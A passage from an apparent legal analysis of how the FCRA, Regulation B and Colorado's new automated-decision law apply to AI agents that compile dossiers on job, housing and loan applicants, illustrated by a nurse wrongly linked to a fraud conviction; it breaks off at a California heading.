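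This is a serious gap. The hospital's agent and a vendor's agent could each open the same four pages, confuse Ana with the same woman and lose her the same job, but she would have rights under the Act only if the vendor's agent did the research. The gap also gives employers a reason to move the work in-house, which language models have made much cheaper.

The Act would apply in two variations of this case. If the agent also buys a conventional background report, the duties attached to that report still apply whether a recruiter or a model reads it, as Bloomberg Government explains. And if several hospitals regularly pooled their dossiers on nurses, the pool could become a consumer reporting agency. Charging no fee might not exempt it, because the definition includes nonprofit cooperatives.

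California law partly fills the gap for job applicants. An employer that looks up records of arrests, convictions or lawsuits without using an agency must generally give the applicant a copy within seven days, unless she has waived that right. It is unclear whether a newspaper's account of a conviction would count as such a record, but an anonymous accusation of theft surely wouldn't.

Suppose Ana's prospective landlord asks a general-purpose assistant whether she would be a good tenant, and the assistant searches the web and mentions the fraud conviction. Its developer may charge a subscription, the assistant has clearly assembled and evaluated information about her, and the landlord uses the answer to decide whether she can have the flat. But the developer offers the assistant for everything from recipes to tax questions, so it is hard to say that the developer gathers information in order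 to supply consumer reports. The landlord's use alone can't make the developer a consumer reporting agency.

The answer could change if the developer advertised the assistant for checking tenants or sold a version for landlords. It is less clear if the developer never promoted this use but knew from its own data that thousands of landlords relied on it. Ana could then point to the Act's reference to expected use, though no court appears to have accepted that argument for a general-purpose assistant.

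### People-search sites

People-search sites compile profiles of private individuals from public records, social media and other sources. Many state in their terms that they are not consumer reporting agencies and that customers may not use the profiles for hiring, renting or lending.

The FTC's action against Spokeo shows the limits of such a disclaimer. The agency alleged that Spokeo had marketed its profiles to recruiters and HR departments for checking job candidates. In 2010 the site changed its terms to forbid this, but according to the FTC it did nothing to make sure that existing customers stopped. Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle the case. The following year, in a post quoted by Kistler and Bhaumik, the FTC warned the makers of background-check apps that the same rules applied to them, and stated in the title that just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough.

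Because Spokeo settled, no court decided whether the FTC was right. The FTC's case also depended on how Spokeo had marketed itself. A site that never marketed itself to employers, and blocks employers it finds using it, would have a much better defence.

Suppose such a site lists the fraud conviction under Ana's name, and an agent copies it into her dossier. If a vendor runs the agent, the site's status hardly matters to Ana, because the vendor is probably a consumer reporting agency itself. If the hospital runs the agent, only the site's operator could be a consumer reporting agency. The agent may have opened the page without anyone at the hospital reading the site's terms, and the operator may not know that an employer was involved. The hospital would then have relied on a false profile, and possibly no one would owe Ana any duties under the FCRA. But if the operator sold bulk access to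 companies that screen applicants, it could hardly claim not to expect this use.

### Courts or legislators

The case for applying the Act to AI dossiers rests first on its wording, which covers "other information on consumers" as well as credit data and makes no exception for new technology. The Act's history also supports this reading. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company with files on 45 million people that recorded their drinking, marital troubles and reputations, mostly from conversations with neighbours. An anonymous post accusing Ana of theft is much the same kind of gossip, and an agent can collect it far more cheaply. The Senate report on the bill expressed concern that people who didn't know why they had been rejected could never tell their side of the story.

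Polenberg replies that Congress designed the Act for credit bureaus and background-check firms, and that courts shouldn't stretch it to fill gaps. The best reason for caution is that companies should have fair warning of what the law forbids. Kistler and Bhaumik want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated within the limitation period. If that were a million people, statutory damages would come to at least $100 million, for conduct that the company could argue no court had ever held unlawful. However, companies already have some protection, because the Act allows statutory damages only for wilful violations.

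Applicants would also find it harder to sue for defamation or negligence if the FCRA applied. Cross had also brought both of those claims, and the court dismissed them because the FCRA bars them against consumer reporting agencies unless the agency acted with malice or intent to injure. An applicant with a strong defamation case might therefore prefer that the FCRA didn't apply.

Polenberg's argument is weak against a vendor that searches the web and sells dossiers, because that is the business Proxmire described. It is stronger for software companies, where the boundary is uncertain. For a hospital or landlord that runs its own agent, he is right that legislators must provide the remedy, since no plausible reading of "third parties" includes the deployer. Some states have started to legislate. Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes notice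 and disclosure duties on those who use the technology for consequential decisions, according to Epstein Becker Green. It can therefore apply to a deployer that never bought a report.

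## Accuracy, disclosure and dispute duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Even if the FCRA covers the vendor that sold the hospital Ana's dossier, some of its duties are hard to apply to an agent that runs a new search each time. Congress wrote the Act's duties for companies that keep files on people.

### Reasonable procedures

The U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures* requires an agency preparing a consumer report to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Because the duty concerns procedures, Ana has to show both that the dossier was inaccurate and that the vendor's procedures were unreasonable. Courts weigh the harm an error could do against the burden of preventing it, as the National Consumer Law Center (2026) explains in a brief to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states.

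FindLaw's *Fraase v. Advantage Credit Bureau* shows that an agency can report inaccurate information and still win in court. Austin Fraase applied for a full-time maintenance job with the parks district in Fargo, North Dakota, and Advantage reported a speeding conviction that belonged to his twin brother, Aaron. Its employee had searched the state courts' website by name and date of birth, but the court had grouped the twins under one case file and listed Austin as an alias of Aaron. In June 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled for Advantage because an agency may rely on a source it reasonably believes to be reputable unless it has notice of systemic problems.

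That rule would protect a vendor that copied a mistake from the nursing register. It would help much less with the anonymous post, since the vendor has no reason to think the author reliable. It wouldn't excuse reporting the fraud conviction, because the newspaper's story was correct and the agent attached it to the wrong woman. The Eighth Circuit distinguished Fraase's case from TransUnion's false match of Sandra Cortez, where the two women's details differed widely. If the hospital supplied Ana's date of birth and the article gave an age that didn't fit, the vendor would be in TransUnion's position.

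A vendor may also need to check sources other than newspapers. The National Consumer Law Center cites a Fourth Circuit decision that a jury could find it unreasonable for an agency to rely on a court clerk's informal opinion about whether a crime was a felony. Other courts have let juries decide whether an agency should have checked the court records directly.

### What would be reasonable for an agent

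No court appears to have decided what counts as reasonable for an AI agent, but the balancing test gives some guidance. Losing a job is a serious harm, and several precautions would take little effort. The vendor could refuse to search on a name alone, compare every identifying detail on a page with the application, and look for the outcome of any criminal charge. Because pages change, it could also fetch each one again just before sending the dossier.

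Varying output is a harder problem. Suppose the agent attaches the fraud conviction to Ana in three runs out of ten. If the vendor ran it three times and reported only the adverse findings that appeared every time, the chance of a false report would fall from 30% to 2.7% (0.3³), provided the runs were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, because the same model would read the same article each time and could repeat the same mistake. The rule would also exclude some true findings, since one that appears in 80% of runs would appear in all three only 51% of the time. It may be better to have a person check any finding on which the runs disagree.

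The rule about notice gives vendors a reason not to test their agents. A vendor whose tests show that its agent often combines records of different people with the same name has notice of a systemic problem and can no longer plead ignorance. Ana would argue that selling reports from an untested agent is itself an unreasonable procedure, and a jury might well agree.

### How much accuracy the Act demands

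The industry argues that Congress cannot have meant to punish every mistake, because it required "reasonable" procedures and "possible" accuracy. In *Fraase*, the Eighth Circuit added that making agencies check whether court records are accurate would substantially raise the cost of reports for both customers and consumers.

The National Consumer Law Center accepts that the Act doesn't make agencies liable for every error, but argues that "maximum possible accuracy" is still a demanding standard and that whether a procedure is reasonable is normally a question for trial. The cost argument has also weakened. The Eighth Circuit took it from a 1994 decision, made when looking further generally meant paying a person to do it. An agent that has already opened dozens of pages can search for a dismissal at little extra cost, although it can't check a courthouse that keeps its records offline.

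Vendors have a better defence if they word their findings carefully. Keith Erickson volunteered to coach his son's Little League team, and a search by name alone returned the sex-offender record of his estranged father, who had the same name. He sued and lost in 2020. The law firm Troutman's *Big News for Background Screening* (2020) explains that, under the ruling, an agency may report a record it hasn't matched to the person if it tells the customer to investigate before attributing it to anyone. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled against Ryan Davis, who shared his name and birthday with a sex offender. The report on Davis had warned about the risk of confusion for people with common names.

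These cases might help Ana's vendor if it wrote that a woman named Ana Silva was convicted of fraud and that the hospital should confirm her identity, but not if it wrote "she was convicted of fraud". But Little League had asked for a name-only search. If the hospital supplied a date of birth, it could reasonably expect the vendor to use it, and a vendor shouldn't be able to skip checking it by putting a standard warning on every dossier.

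Courts also disagree about whether a technically accurate but misleading report counts as inaccurate. The Fourth Circuit holds that it does if it is misleading enough to be expected to do harm. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, took a narrower approach on 30 July 2026. A woman's credit report showed that she had completed bankruptcy but also listed a mortgage balance of $145,952, which she called misleading. The court upheld the dismissal of her suit because she had not alleged a factual inaccuracy, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

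The difference matters for Ana's old charge because prosecutors did charge her. In the Fourth Circuit, she would have a strong argument that leaving out the dismissal made the dossier inaccurate, but in the Seventh, the vendor could answer that every word was correct.

### Old charges

She may not need that argument, because the Act bars agencies from reporting most adverse items more than seven years old. Convictions are exempt, so the limit would never remove the fraud story.

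The leading case on old charges is the Ninth Circuit's *Moran v. The Screening Pros* (2019). Gabriel Moran applied for a flat in a California affordable housing development in February 2010, and the landlord turned him down after The Screening Pros sent a report listing a 2006 conviction and three dismissed charges. One of those charges, for being under the influence of a controlled substance, dated from May 2000 and was dismissed in March 2004. The Act's seven-year limit on reporting it had passed if the period began with the charge, but not if it began with the dismissal.

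The majority counted from the charge and held that an agency can't avoid the limit by reporting only the dismissal, because that would reveal the charge. Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented. He considered a dismissal an adverse item with its own date, and pointed out that courts often dismiss a charge after the defendant has pleaded guilty and completed probation.

On the majority's reading, Ana's nine-year-old charge is too old, no matter how recently the court dismissed it. The agent must therefore find the date of the charge and not just the date of the page. The page could be much newer than the charge, for example if a content farm rewrote the story last month.

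The limit doesn't apply to jobs expected to pay $75,000 a year or more, or to loans of at least $150,000. The rule should keep the charge out of the dossiers for Ana's flat and car loan, but perhaps not out of the hospital's, because many American nurses earn more than $75,000.

A report can also include an old event as the explanation for a current one. In the Ninth Circuit's *Grijalva v. ADP Screening & Selection Services Inc* (2025), ADP reported that the government had excluded a woman from federal health-care programmes because she had lost her nursing licence in 2011. The court held that ADP could report the exclusion, which was still in force, but not the loss of the licence more than seven years earlier. An AI agent that adds background to its findings could easily make the same mistake.

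### Public records in reports for employers

The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* gives job applicants extra protection. When an agency reports public-record information that is likely to hurt someone's chances of getting a job, it must either notify the applicant at the time, giving the employer's name and address, or maintain "strict procedures" to keep the information "complete and up to date". For an arrest, indictment or conviction, that means reporting its current public-record status.

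So if Ana's salary lets the vendor report the old charge to the hospital, the vendor must either notify her or have strict procedures for including the dismissal. A notice would help because it would reach her before the hospital had gone far with its decision, but it only has to state that the vendor is reporting public-record information. She would still need to ask what the information was.

The stricter duty seems to apply even when the agent learns of a criminal conviction from a news article, because the conviction is still a matter of public record. A vendor might argue that it reports news articles and not public records, but that reading would let an agency avoid the stricter duty by choosing a less reliable source. The anonymous post is different, because an accusation on a forum is not a public record.

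Agencies that buy records in bulk often fail to update them. *Background Check Co. Reported Outdated Info, Suit Says* (Konieczny, 2026) describes a proposed class action in Colorado that accuses a California company of reporting outdated criminal warrants. In *Doe v. InformData*, the case in which the National Consumer Law Center filed its brief, a man says a screening company reported records that a Delaware court had expunged, or ordered removed from the files. The trial judge found no inaccuracy, partly because there was no public record of the expungement. The Center argues that it is misleading to report a record that no longer exists. The CFPB took the same view in guidance issued in January 2024, but withdrew it in May 2025 along with 66 other documents.

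Even if the Center wins, agents will still have difficulty with expunged charges. A court can clear its own files but can't remove articles from a newspaper's archive. An agent that finds an article about a charge but no matching court record can't tell whether the court expunged the case, keeps its records offline, or was the wrong court to search.

### Seeing the file and its sources

Anyone who proves her identity can ask an agency for all the information in her file and its sources. The agency must also name everyone who obtained a report on her for employment in the past two years, or for other purposes in the past year, so Ana could learn whether her landlord and lender had bought dossiers from the same vendor. But the Act doesn't require agencies to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors", so the vendor could send her the four pages and withhold the score it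 calculated from them.

FindLaw's *Brauer v. ExamOne World Wide Inc* shows why people need to know where the information in their files came from. Lars Brauer applied for life insurance in 2021, and according to his complaint, ExamOne reported seven medicines that doctors had prescribed to his baby son. When he asked for his file, the company attributed the records to "databases of pharmacy benefit managers and other data contributors", so he couldn't trace the mistake. ExamOne argued that he had asked for his file and not for its sources. In 2023 a federal judge in California rejected that argument and let his claim proceed. Ana couldn't trace a mistake either if a vendor told her only that it used "publicly available web pages".

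A vendor might try to use an exception in the Act that lets an agency withhold sources it acquired solely for an "investigative consumer report" and used for nothing else. A person who sues can still obtain those sources through the court. The FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2018) defines such a report as covering information about someone's character or reputation that comes from "personal interviews" with neighbours, friends, associates or others who may have that knowledge. Reading a web page isn't an interview, even if a neighbour wrote the page. An agent that phoned or messaged Ana's former colleagues with questions would come much closer to conducting one.

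The exception would also burden the vendor more than it helped. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of investigative consumer reports*, the hospital would have to tell Ana in writing that it might obtain such a report, no later than three days after requesting it. The vendor would have to verify any criminal record within the 30 days before it sent the report. If an interview produced a damaging claim, the vendor would need reasonable procedures to confirm it with someone who had independent and direct knowledge, unless the person interviewed was the best possible source. This leaves a strange gap in the law, because an investigator must normally look for confirmation if a neighbour says in an interview that Ana is a thief, but only the general duty of accuracy applies if the neighbour posts the same accusation anonymously.

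California has closed part of this gap. Since 1998 its statute has defined investigative reports to include information about character obtained "through any means", as the Ninth Circuit explained in Moran's case.

### If the vendor stored nothing

The Act defines a file as all the information about a person that an agency has "recorded and retained", regardless of how it is stored. That should include saved pages, chat logs and old dossiers. But if the vendor deletes everything after delivery, Ana's file may be empty when she asks for it. The right to dispute covers only items in the file, so she could lose that right too. Her best chance would be to get the hospital's copy and send it to the vendor.

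Missing records can also hurt a consumer in court. In *Fraase*, neither side could produce a record of what the court website had displayed during the search. Fraase argued that the employees might have seen two different driver's licence numbers, but he had no evidence that they did. When an AI agent does the search, the page may have changed by the time anyone sues, and running the agent again may not reproduce the old result. The Act doesn't spell out a duty to keep copies, but there is a good argument that reasonable procedures for such a system include keeping them, because otherwise the vendor can't investigate its own mistakes.

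### Disputing an item

If the file does contain something wrong, Ana can dispute it free of charge. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets the timetable:

| Deadline | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| 5 business days after the dispute arrives | Notify whoever provided the item |
| 30 days, or up to 45 if Ana sends more evidence in that time | Investigate, then correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable |
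| 5 business days after finishing | Send her the results and a revised report |
| 15 days after she asks | Describe how it checked the item |

The vendor can skip much of this paperwork if it deletes the item within three business days and promptly phones Ana to tell her. A sensible vendor would do that for the fraud conviction, since her date of birth could settle the matter. Ana can then have the vendor notify any employer that received the item in the past two years, and anyone else who received it in the past six months.

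The anonymous post is harder for her to dispute. The vendor can't verify that she stole anything, which suggests that it must delete the accusation. The vendor might reply that it reported only that the post exists, which anyone can confirm by opening the page. But that doesn't address the hospital's concern, which is whether she stole.

Suing over a refusal to delete the post would be harder. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit required an "objectively and readily verifiable inaccuracy" in a case against a company that supplied information to credit bureaus. Orrick (2026) summarised a case in May in which a court applied that decision to the bureaus themselves. The bureaus had deleted a disputed debt, then restored it after the dealer and the financing company confirmed the transaction, and the consumer's claims failed. So although the vendor must delete what it can't verify, a court may refuse to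 hear Ana's complaint because she can't readily disprove the post.

If the agent missed an applicant's licence, she can dispute an item as incomplete, but an agency probably has no duty under the Act to add a favourable item that it never collected.

If the vendor can't resolve a dispute, Ana may add a short statement. The vendor may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her with the writing. In any later report containing the item, the vendor must mark the item as disputed and include her statement or a fair summary.

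### When the page stays online

Even after the vendor deletes the fraud conviction from Ana's file, its agent could find the article again next month. The Act addresses a similar problem by requiring agencies to maintain reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing in a person's file or reports. They may restore it only if whoever furnished it certifies that it is complete and accurate, which a newspaper with no ties to the vendor is unlikely to do.

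For an agent, this means that a correction must still apply the next time it searches. The vendor could store the article's web address with a note that it concerns another Ana Silva, and check every new dossier against such notes. But other sites may carry the same story, so the vendor would also need to record the finding itself, such as "2019 fraud conviction, different date of birth", and keep enough of Ana's details to recognise her. A company that promises to delete everything therefore can't also ensure that her correction lasts.

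Nothing in these rules binds a different vendor that finds the article for the first time. Ana would have to start again.

### What she must prove and what she can win

To win damages for the inaccurate dossier, Ana must prove that the vendor's unreasonable procedures caused her harm. Fraase got his job on schedule, and the trial court found he had suffered no damages. Ana lost her job, but the vendor could argue that the hospital would have rejected her anyway. If her risk score would still have exceeded the hospital's limit without the fraud conviction, she would also have to show that the old charge shouldn't have counted.

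If the vendor was negligent, the applicant can recover her actual losses and her lawyer's fees. If the vendor broke the Act wilfully, she can claim statutory damages without proving a loss, and the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* lets the court add punitive damages. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of its occurrence, so the time limit can expire before she learns that the vendor compiled a dossier on her.

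Moran won his first appeal in 2019 but recovered nothing under the FCRA. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court held in *Moran v. The Screening Pros* (2022) that the company had been neither wilful nor negligent, because its reading of the Act was not objectively unreasonable. No appeals court had decided the question when the company sent its report, the FTC's guidance at the time appeared to support that reading, and one of the three judges in the first appeal had agreed with it. ADP avoided liability for a similar reason in 2025.

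This is a serious weakness for people judged by AI agents, because many of the legal questions are new. The first vendor to argue that news articles aren't public records may lose the argument and still pay nothing. But the defence covers only mistakes about what the Act means, so it wouldn't excuse a vendor that had Ana's date of birth and failed to compare it with the article.

Regulators can act where individuals can't, and the FTC can seek civil penalties for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice. That power would suit cases where an agent repeatedly mixes up the records of people who share a name. The CFPB seems less likely to help. In 2025 its new leadership stopped defending the agency's rule on medical debt in credit reports and, together with the trade associations that had sued over the rule, asked a judge to strike it down, according to the law firm Hudson Cook (2026).

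## What US applicants must be told after a refusal

Ana can dispute a vendor's findings only if she learns they exist. US law sometimes requires a deployer to send an *adverse-action notice* when it refuses applicants or offers them worse terms. What the notice must contain depends on whether the person applied for a job, a flat or a loan, and on who did the research.

### Federal notices

The table shows what federal law requires of each deployer if it turns Ana down because of what an agent found. The middle column applies if the vendor's dossier counts as a consumer report.

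| Decision | The findings came from a consumer reporting agency | The deployer searched for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Before ordering the report, the hospital gives her a separate written notice and gets her written permission. Before refusing, it gives her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. After refusing, it names the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute it | Nothing |
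| Flat | After refusing, the landlord names the agency and explains how to get a free copy and dispute it | Nothing |
| Car loan | The lender sends the same notice as the landlord, plus the specific reasons for refusing or an offer to provide them | The lender gives the specific reasons or offers to provide them, and tells her that she can ask about the outside information it used |

The rule for employers is the most useful, because it applies before the decision. Under section 1681b(b)(3) of the FCRA, an employer that intends to reject an applicant even partly because of a consumer report must first give them a copy. Ana could then see the fraud conviction and send the hospital proof of her date of birth while the job is still open. The Act doesn't say how long the hospital must wait for her reply. Many employers allow five business days, which FTC staff called reasonable in a 1997 letter.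 An employer breaks the rule if its software rejects everyone above a set risk score as soon as the dossier arrives, because applicants have no time to respond.

The hospital only has to give Ana a copy of what the vendor sent. If that was a score and two sentences, she has to ask the vendor for the pages they were based on.

Courts disagree about whether applicants should get the chance to explain accurate information or only to correct mistakes. In *Long v. SEPTA* (2018), Philadelphia's transit authority had rejected applicants with drug convictions without first sending them their reports. The reports were accurate, but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let the applicants sue because they had lost the chance to respond. In *Schumacher v. SC Data Center* (2022), the Eighth Circuit held that the Act gives no clear right to explain accurate information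 before an employer acts on it. The disagreement could matter to Ana if her dossier correctly reports both the old charge and its dismissal, and she only wants to tell the hospital what happened.

The general notice, under section 1681m(a), comes after the refusal and applies to all three decisions. It must name the agency and say that the agency didn't make the decision and can't explain it. It must also tell Ana that she has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report and that she can dispute errors in it. If the deployer used a credit score, the notice must disclose the score too. But the section doesn't require a reason for the refusal, so a landlord can comply without mentioning fraud. Most courts that have considered the question hold that only government agencies can enforce this section, so Ana probably couldn't sue a landlord for not sending the notice.

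If the deployer did its own research, only the borrower has a federal right to an explanation. Section 1681m(b) applies when a lender refuses personal credit, or charges more for it, because of information from someone other than a consumer reporting agency. The lender must tell the borrower that she can ask about the information. If she asks in writing within 60 days, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information."

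The section should cover a lender's own web search as well as the more obvious example of a lender phoning a borrower's employer. It covers information about character and reputation, and neither a newspaper nor an anonymous author is a consumer reporting agency. The section requires the lender to disclose the nature of the information but not its source, so the lender could answer "a news report of a criminal conviction" without naming the newspaper. Even that would be enough for Ana to suspect mistaken identity.

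### "Information found online" as a reason

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives refused borrowers the right to know why they were refused. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days.

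| What the car lender writes | Is it specific enough? |
|---|---|
| "Information found online" | No. It says where the lender looked, not what it found |
| "Your risk score was too high" | No. The regulation says that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason |
| "Unfavourable media coverage" | Probably not. It could mean the conviction or the old charge |
| "Reported conviction for fraud" | Yes, if the conviction was a principal reason |

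The regulation's official commentary supports the first answer. If a lender refuses someone because of unpaid debts on her credit report, it has to tell her that the debts were the reason, not just that it used a credit report.

A specific reason helps Ana even when it is false. If the lender cited a conviction, she would know immediately that it wasn't hers. But the lender doesn't have to explain why it thought the conviction was hers. The commentary, for example, lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

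The stated reasons must also be the real ones. A lender with a conventional points system can calculate which factors lowered an applicant's score the most. This is harder when a language model gives a verdict and writes its own justification, because the justification may not match what influenced the verdict. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose average risk is above 0.4, and its agent gives Ana the same scores as in the earlier illustration, where the fraud conviction raised her average risk from 0.37 to 0.5. The conviction is a principal reason for the refusal, even if the model's justification mentions only the old charge.

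In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't simply tick the nearest reason on Regulation B's sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of her spending habits would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The CFPB has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation itself. The changes to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 would not change that duty. They dealt with discrimination claims based on unequal effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

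Regulation B doesn't require the lender to consider Ana's answer. Even if the lender accepted her proof that she is a different person, it could still refuse the loan.

### Colorado's new law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) fills much of the gap in federal law, because it regulates deployers that use automated systems in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing and lending, whether or not they bought a report. Small landlords and nonprofits aren't exempt. Healthcare providers are exempt from much of the act, but not when hiring, so the hospital would have to comply.

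The act applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but it may not be enforceable at first. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier Colorado law that this one replaces, and enforcement is suspended, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The recruiter Staney explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. The state attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but Staney noted in early December that they were not yet final.

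Under the act, the hospital must give Ana notice that it uses such a system before it uses the agent, although a prominent notice on its website is enough. If it then turns her down, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain her rights and how she can find out more, including the name of the system, who developed it, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.

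The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an early draft of the rules from August, went into more detail about the second notice. It required specific reasons, much as Regulation B does. If a score was a principal reason, the deployer had to disclose it and the data behind it. The deployer also had to identify any inference it gave as a reason and any information that was missing. The latter would help an applicant whose professional licence the agent missed because a CAPTCHA blocked the register. Under the draft, a deployer that can't explain how the system influenced its decision hasn't complied.

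But the August draft also let a deployer that already had to send an adverse-action notice under the FCRA reuse that notice if it added the details about the system and the applicant's rights. The deployer didn't have to add the plain-language description of the decision. Since the FCRA doesn't require the notice to give a reason, a hospital that bought Ana's dossier could tell her less than one that ran its own agent. The act itself gives a similar option only to lenders, and only if the federal notice also meets the state's requirements.

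### When a dossier is only a summary

The act has two exceptions for summaries. One excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The other excludes systems that summarise information for human review without producing a score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction or other inference that materially influences the decision. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

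Suppose the hospital's agent could hand over any of three dossiers about Ana. The first is a risk score of 0.5, which falls outside both exceptions, so the act applies if the score influences the decision. The second is a list of four links under the heading "Pages that mention the name Ana Silva", which is probably exempt. The third reads: "Ana Silva is a registered nurse. In 2019 she was convicted of fraud."

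The hospital would call the third dossier a summary. But the agent inferred that the nurse and the convicted woman are the same person, and the second exception doesn't apply if that inference influenced the decision. The hospital would therefore prefer the first exception, which has no such limit. The word "solely" would be an obstacle, because an agent that writes queries, chooses pages and matches identities does more than summarise. The exception's odd reference to "human review of administrative processing" may also limit it to paperwork.

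If courts read the exceptions broadly, employers could avoid the act by removing the score and keeping the text. This could easily leave applicants worse off, because a recruiter may find it harder to ignore a sentence about a fraud conviction than a score of 0.5.

The act exempts a general-purpose assistant that answers questions in ordinary language if its terms of use forbid such decisions and it isn't marketed, configured or "intended by a person" for them. A landlord who asks an assistant whether to accept Ana intends to use it for such a decision, so the exemption may not protect him.

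There are also exemptions for fraud prevention and money-laundering controls, which should cover banks' adverse-media screening. A car lender whose agent found a fraud conviction might claim that the agent was preventing fraud too, but that argument is weak if the agent was looking for anything unfavourable about Ana, including old charges and anonymous gossip.

### Did the finding affect the decision?

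Ana can't know whether a recruiter would have rejected her anyway. The adopted rules therefore presume that a score, ranking, classification or recommendation influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. The deployer can try to prove otherwise. According to Staney, it can show evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the deployer has decided against the system's output also helps.

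The rules give the example of a hiring manager who interviews every candidate, reviews their work and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't.

The version of the draft rules published in October presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. This is true, but someone has to bear the burden of proof, and only the hospital has evidence of how it decided.

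A bigger problem is that the presumption may be too easy to rebut. Suppose a manager interviews Ana for an hour, likes her, then reads that she was convicted of fraud. The interview shows that he considered other information, but not that he ignored the conviction. If the interview is enough to rebut the presumption, the hospital may not have to tell Ana about the finding that led it to reject her.

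### Naming the sources

How useful Colorado's notice is to Ana depends heavily on what "sources" means. She learns little if the hospital can answer "news sites and public records". The August draft required deployers to name each source, including the original source when the information came through a data broker. Under the October draft, deployers still had to name sources and were presumed to know where their vendors get information.

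The act refers to "the types, categories, and sources of personal data". The most natural reading is that types and categories describe the data, while sources are where it came from. Crenshaw wants deployers to disclose only categories of source, arguing that the act wouldn't need to mention categories if it required every source by name. But "types" and "categories" would still have a purpose, because naming a newspaper doesn't tell Ana whether the hospital used her criminal record or her work history.

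He also argues that tracing every source may be impossible for companies that handle many applications through several vendors. This concern is reasonable for data brokers but less convincing for an agent that opens web pages, because the software has each page's address and can easily save it. Finding the original source is harder, because if a content farm copied the newspaper's story, the hospital may know only about the copy.

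The act weakens this duty in two ways. A deployer has to provide these details only "to the extent" that it receives the necessary information from the developer, though developers must supply what deployers reasonably need. Deployers can also withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant that they are withholding something. A vendor could plausibly protect its prompts and scoring method this way. The address of a public newspaper article seems much harder to call a trade secret, although a vendor might claim that its selection of sources is one.

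### Correction and human review

After a refusal, Ana can ask for her personal data and correct any factual errors. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the new act lifts that exclusion for corrections. The act doesn't require deployers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

An identity match could be treated as either a fact or a prediction. If the dossier lists a fraud conviction for Ana, that is a factual error she can disprove. If it gives a 72% chance that the article is about her, the hospital could call this a prediction and refuse to change it. That would be a poor reading of the act, because whether the article is about her is a question of fact, but the act's wording still gives vendors a reason to express facts as probabilities.

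The act also uses the privacy law's definition of personal data, which excludes public government records and information people have made public themselves. If the agent misread the nursing register, the hospital could therefore argue that Ana has no right to a correction. The definition should cover the newspaper report and the anonymous post, since neither the government nor Ana published them.

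If the hospital didn't hold the data, the October draft gave it 15 days to send Ana a list of every third party that did, with instructions for exercising her rights with each. Crenshaw thinks 15 days is too short and wants deployers to identify only whoever supplied the data to them directly. For Ana, that supplier would usually be the vendor, the company she most needs to find.

She can also ask for *meaningful human review*. Under the act, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to conduct the review, and must not default to the system's output. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and have enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. Rereading the dossier wouldn't be enough. For the fraud conviction, the reviewer should open the article and compare the age of the woman it describes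 with Ana's. For the old charge, they should look at the court's dismissal.

Staney reports that the adopted rules don't allow AI to assist with the review. This should stop a second model from repeating the first one's mistake, but it also rules out some sensible uses, such as using a model to find the court record.

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed with the state in October, argues that a right to review is of little use unless people can find out the grounds for the decision and investigate what may be wrong. A review could be of little use to Ana if the hospital's notice mentioned only "criminal history", because she might think it meant the dismissed charge and send the reviewer evidence about the wrong case.

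The right to review has two other problems. Deployers have to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a hospital that rejects 2,000 applicants for one post may say that it can't reconsider them all. A review can also come too late. The hospital has 30 days to send the notice and then 45 days to complete a review. Even if Ana asks on the day the notice arrives, she could wait 75 days after the refusal for an answer, and the act doesn't require the hospital to keep the job open.

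Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. His office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the office $46,190 to implement the act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. With those resources, the office is unlikely to investigate one nurse's complaint.

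### California

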